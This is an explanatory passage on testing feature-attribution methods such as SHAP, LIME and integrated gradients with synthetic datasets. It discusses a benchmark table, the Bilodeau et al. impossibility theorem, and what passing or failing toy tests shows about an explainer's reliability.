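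| Explainer | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions | Adult Income | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

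LIME ranks near the top when the rule is linear and last when features interact. AGOP-IxG ranks first on all three synthetic tasks but last on Adult Income. The difference behind that reversal is small, since all five methods are within 2% of each other on Adult Income. The scoring also differs, because the Adult Income test averages the explanations into one global ranking, while the synthetic tests score each explanation separately.

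The lead on synthetic data also warrants some caution. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on noisy training labels but only about 85% on new data, so they had memorized some of the noise, probably by using irrelevant features. A method that filters those features out will score better against the answer key even where the network used them.

### The impossibility theorem and its conditions

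Benchmarks can test only a limited number of models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can conclude from a feature's score when the model could be almost anything. The user wants to decide between two possible local behaviors, such as whether raising income slightly would raise or lower the chance of a loan. They proved that the score is no better than guessing under these conditions:

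1. The explainer is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference inputs.
2. It is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
3. The feature can take values throughout the small range in question and somewhat beyond it, and the reference inputs include some of the values beyond it.
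4. The possible models include ones that combine either local behavior with simple piecewise-linear behavior elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.
5. The user sees only the explainer's output, and the conclusion has to be reliable for every model in the class.

Any decision rule then has a success rate for each of the two behaviors, measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem limits the sum of these two rates to 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

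In Orange Skin, for example, X2's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is zero at X2 = 1, and it would still be zero if the rule had −X2² instead of X2². Raising X2 from 1 increases the log-odds under the first rule but lowers them under the second, so a user can't tell from the score which will happen.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and gradients remain reliable for small enough changes. The theorem also doesn't mean that SHAP must do badly on Orange Skin, where the tester knows the formula and only asks which features it contains. Caraker and colleagues say the theorem shows that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

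A worst-case theorem might not matter in practice if the bad models never occurred, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to determine if increasing a feature would raise the prediction, and if the prediction was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

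Their theorem assumes a rich class of models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can also fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

### What failure and success imply

Failure on a simple dataset can be strong evidence against a method. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a method can explain any model. But the tester has to know that the model uses the true features, and the features counted as correct have to be the ones the method is meant to identify. The second condition isn't met if a gradient is marked wrong for missing a switch feature whose value is far from the switching point, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the input.

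How far a failure carries over depends on its cause. LIME seems to fail on Syn1 because it uses a linear model, so it should also do badly on other rules with interactions, as it did in Katakam's benchmark, where it came last on the interaction task. L2X's failure on Syn1 disappeared with a larger training set, so that failure doesn't imply that L2X will struggle with every interaction.

Success on a synthetic dataset is weaker evidence than failure. REAL-X found all the true features in Syn2 when the features were independent, but only half of them when the same formula used credit-card bills as features. The perfect score showed only that REAL-X could handle that formula with those independent features and settings.

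The easier a test is to pass, the weaker a pass is as evidence compared with a failure. Suppose 95% of generally reliable explainers pass a test, and so do 70% of unreliable ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that an explainer is reliable by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while a failure divides them by 0.30/0.05, or 6. These percentages are invented, but Orange Skin was an easy test in 2018, when all six explainers came close to the best possible score.

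### The case for toy tests

The main argument for such simple data is that the alternatives also have serious problems. On real data, testers often delete the features that an explainer ranks highest and check how much worse the model's predictions get. Without retraining, the model has to make predictions from inputs unlike its training data. Retraining avoids this, but redundant features can then hide the effect of the deletion. For example, if the data contains two copies of income and testers delete the one the model used, the retrained model can use the other and may be just as accurate, so a correct explanation gets a poor score.

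Synthetic data also make it possible to calculate exactly some quantities that can only be estimated from real data. Liu and colleagues point out that when the distribution is known, a tester can calculate how the missing features should vary given any set of known ones, while a real dataset may contain hardly any relevant examples.

Synthetic datasets also make it easier to diagnose why a method fails. A tester can change the correlation, the number of noise features or the amount of training data one at a time and see which change causes a failure. Hide&Seek takes about five seconds to train and explain 10,000 points, so even a large set of such experiments is practical. With a real dataset, the tester would have to find another one that differed in just one respect.

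Some useful tests also fall between toy data and real data. The credit-card and housing tests keep real features and invent only the labels. Liu and colleagues generated artificial wine data with the same correlations as a real wine dataset and took the quality ratings from similar real wines. They still expect a gap between synthetic and real data, and recommend human trials before anyone relies on an explainer.

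### What a paper can claim from these scores

The results on independent features support the claim that, with 10,000 training points and the published settings, Hide&Seek finds the features in the switching rules more reliably than INVASE. They are not evidence that Hide&Seek explains credit decisions better. In the credit-card test, the best method depends on the rule, and none of those rules determines who defaults.

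To support a broader claim, researchers should at least report each dataset separately, vary the correlation between features, and test more than one kind of model. They should also explain what their scores mean. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this purpose because, they argue, an attribution is meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the reference input and how the method represents a missing feature.

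For a bank choosing an explainer, the most relevant test would use its own customers' features and several rules like those its model might have learned. A method that failed this test would be a poor choice even with a perfect score on Syn1 to Syn6.
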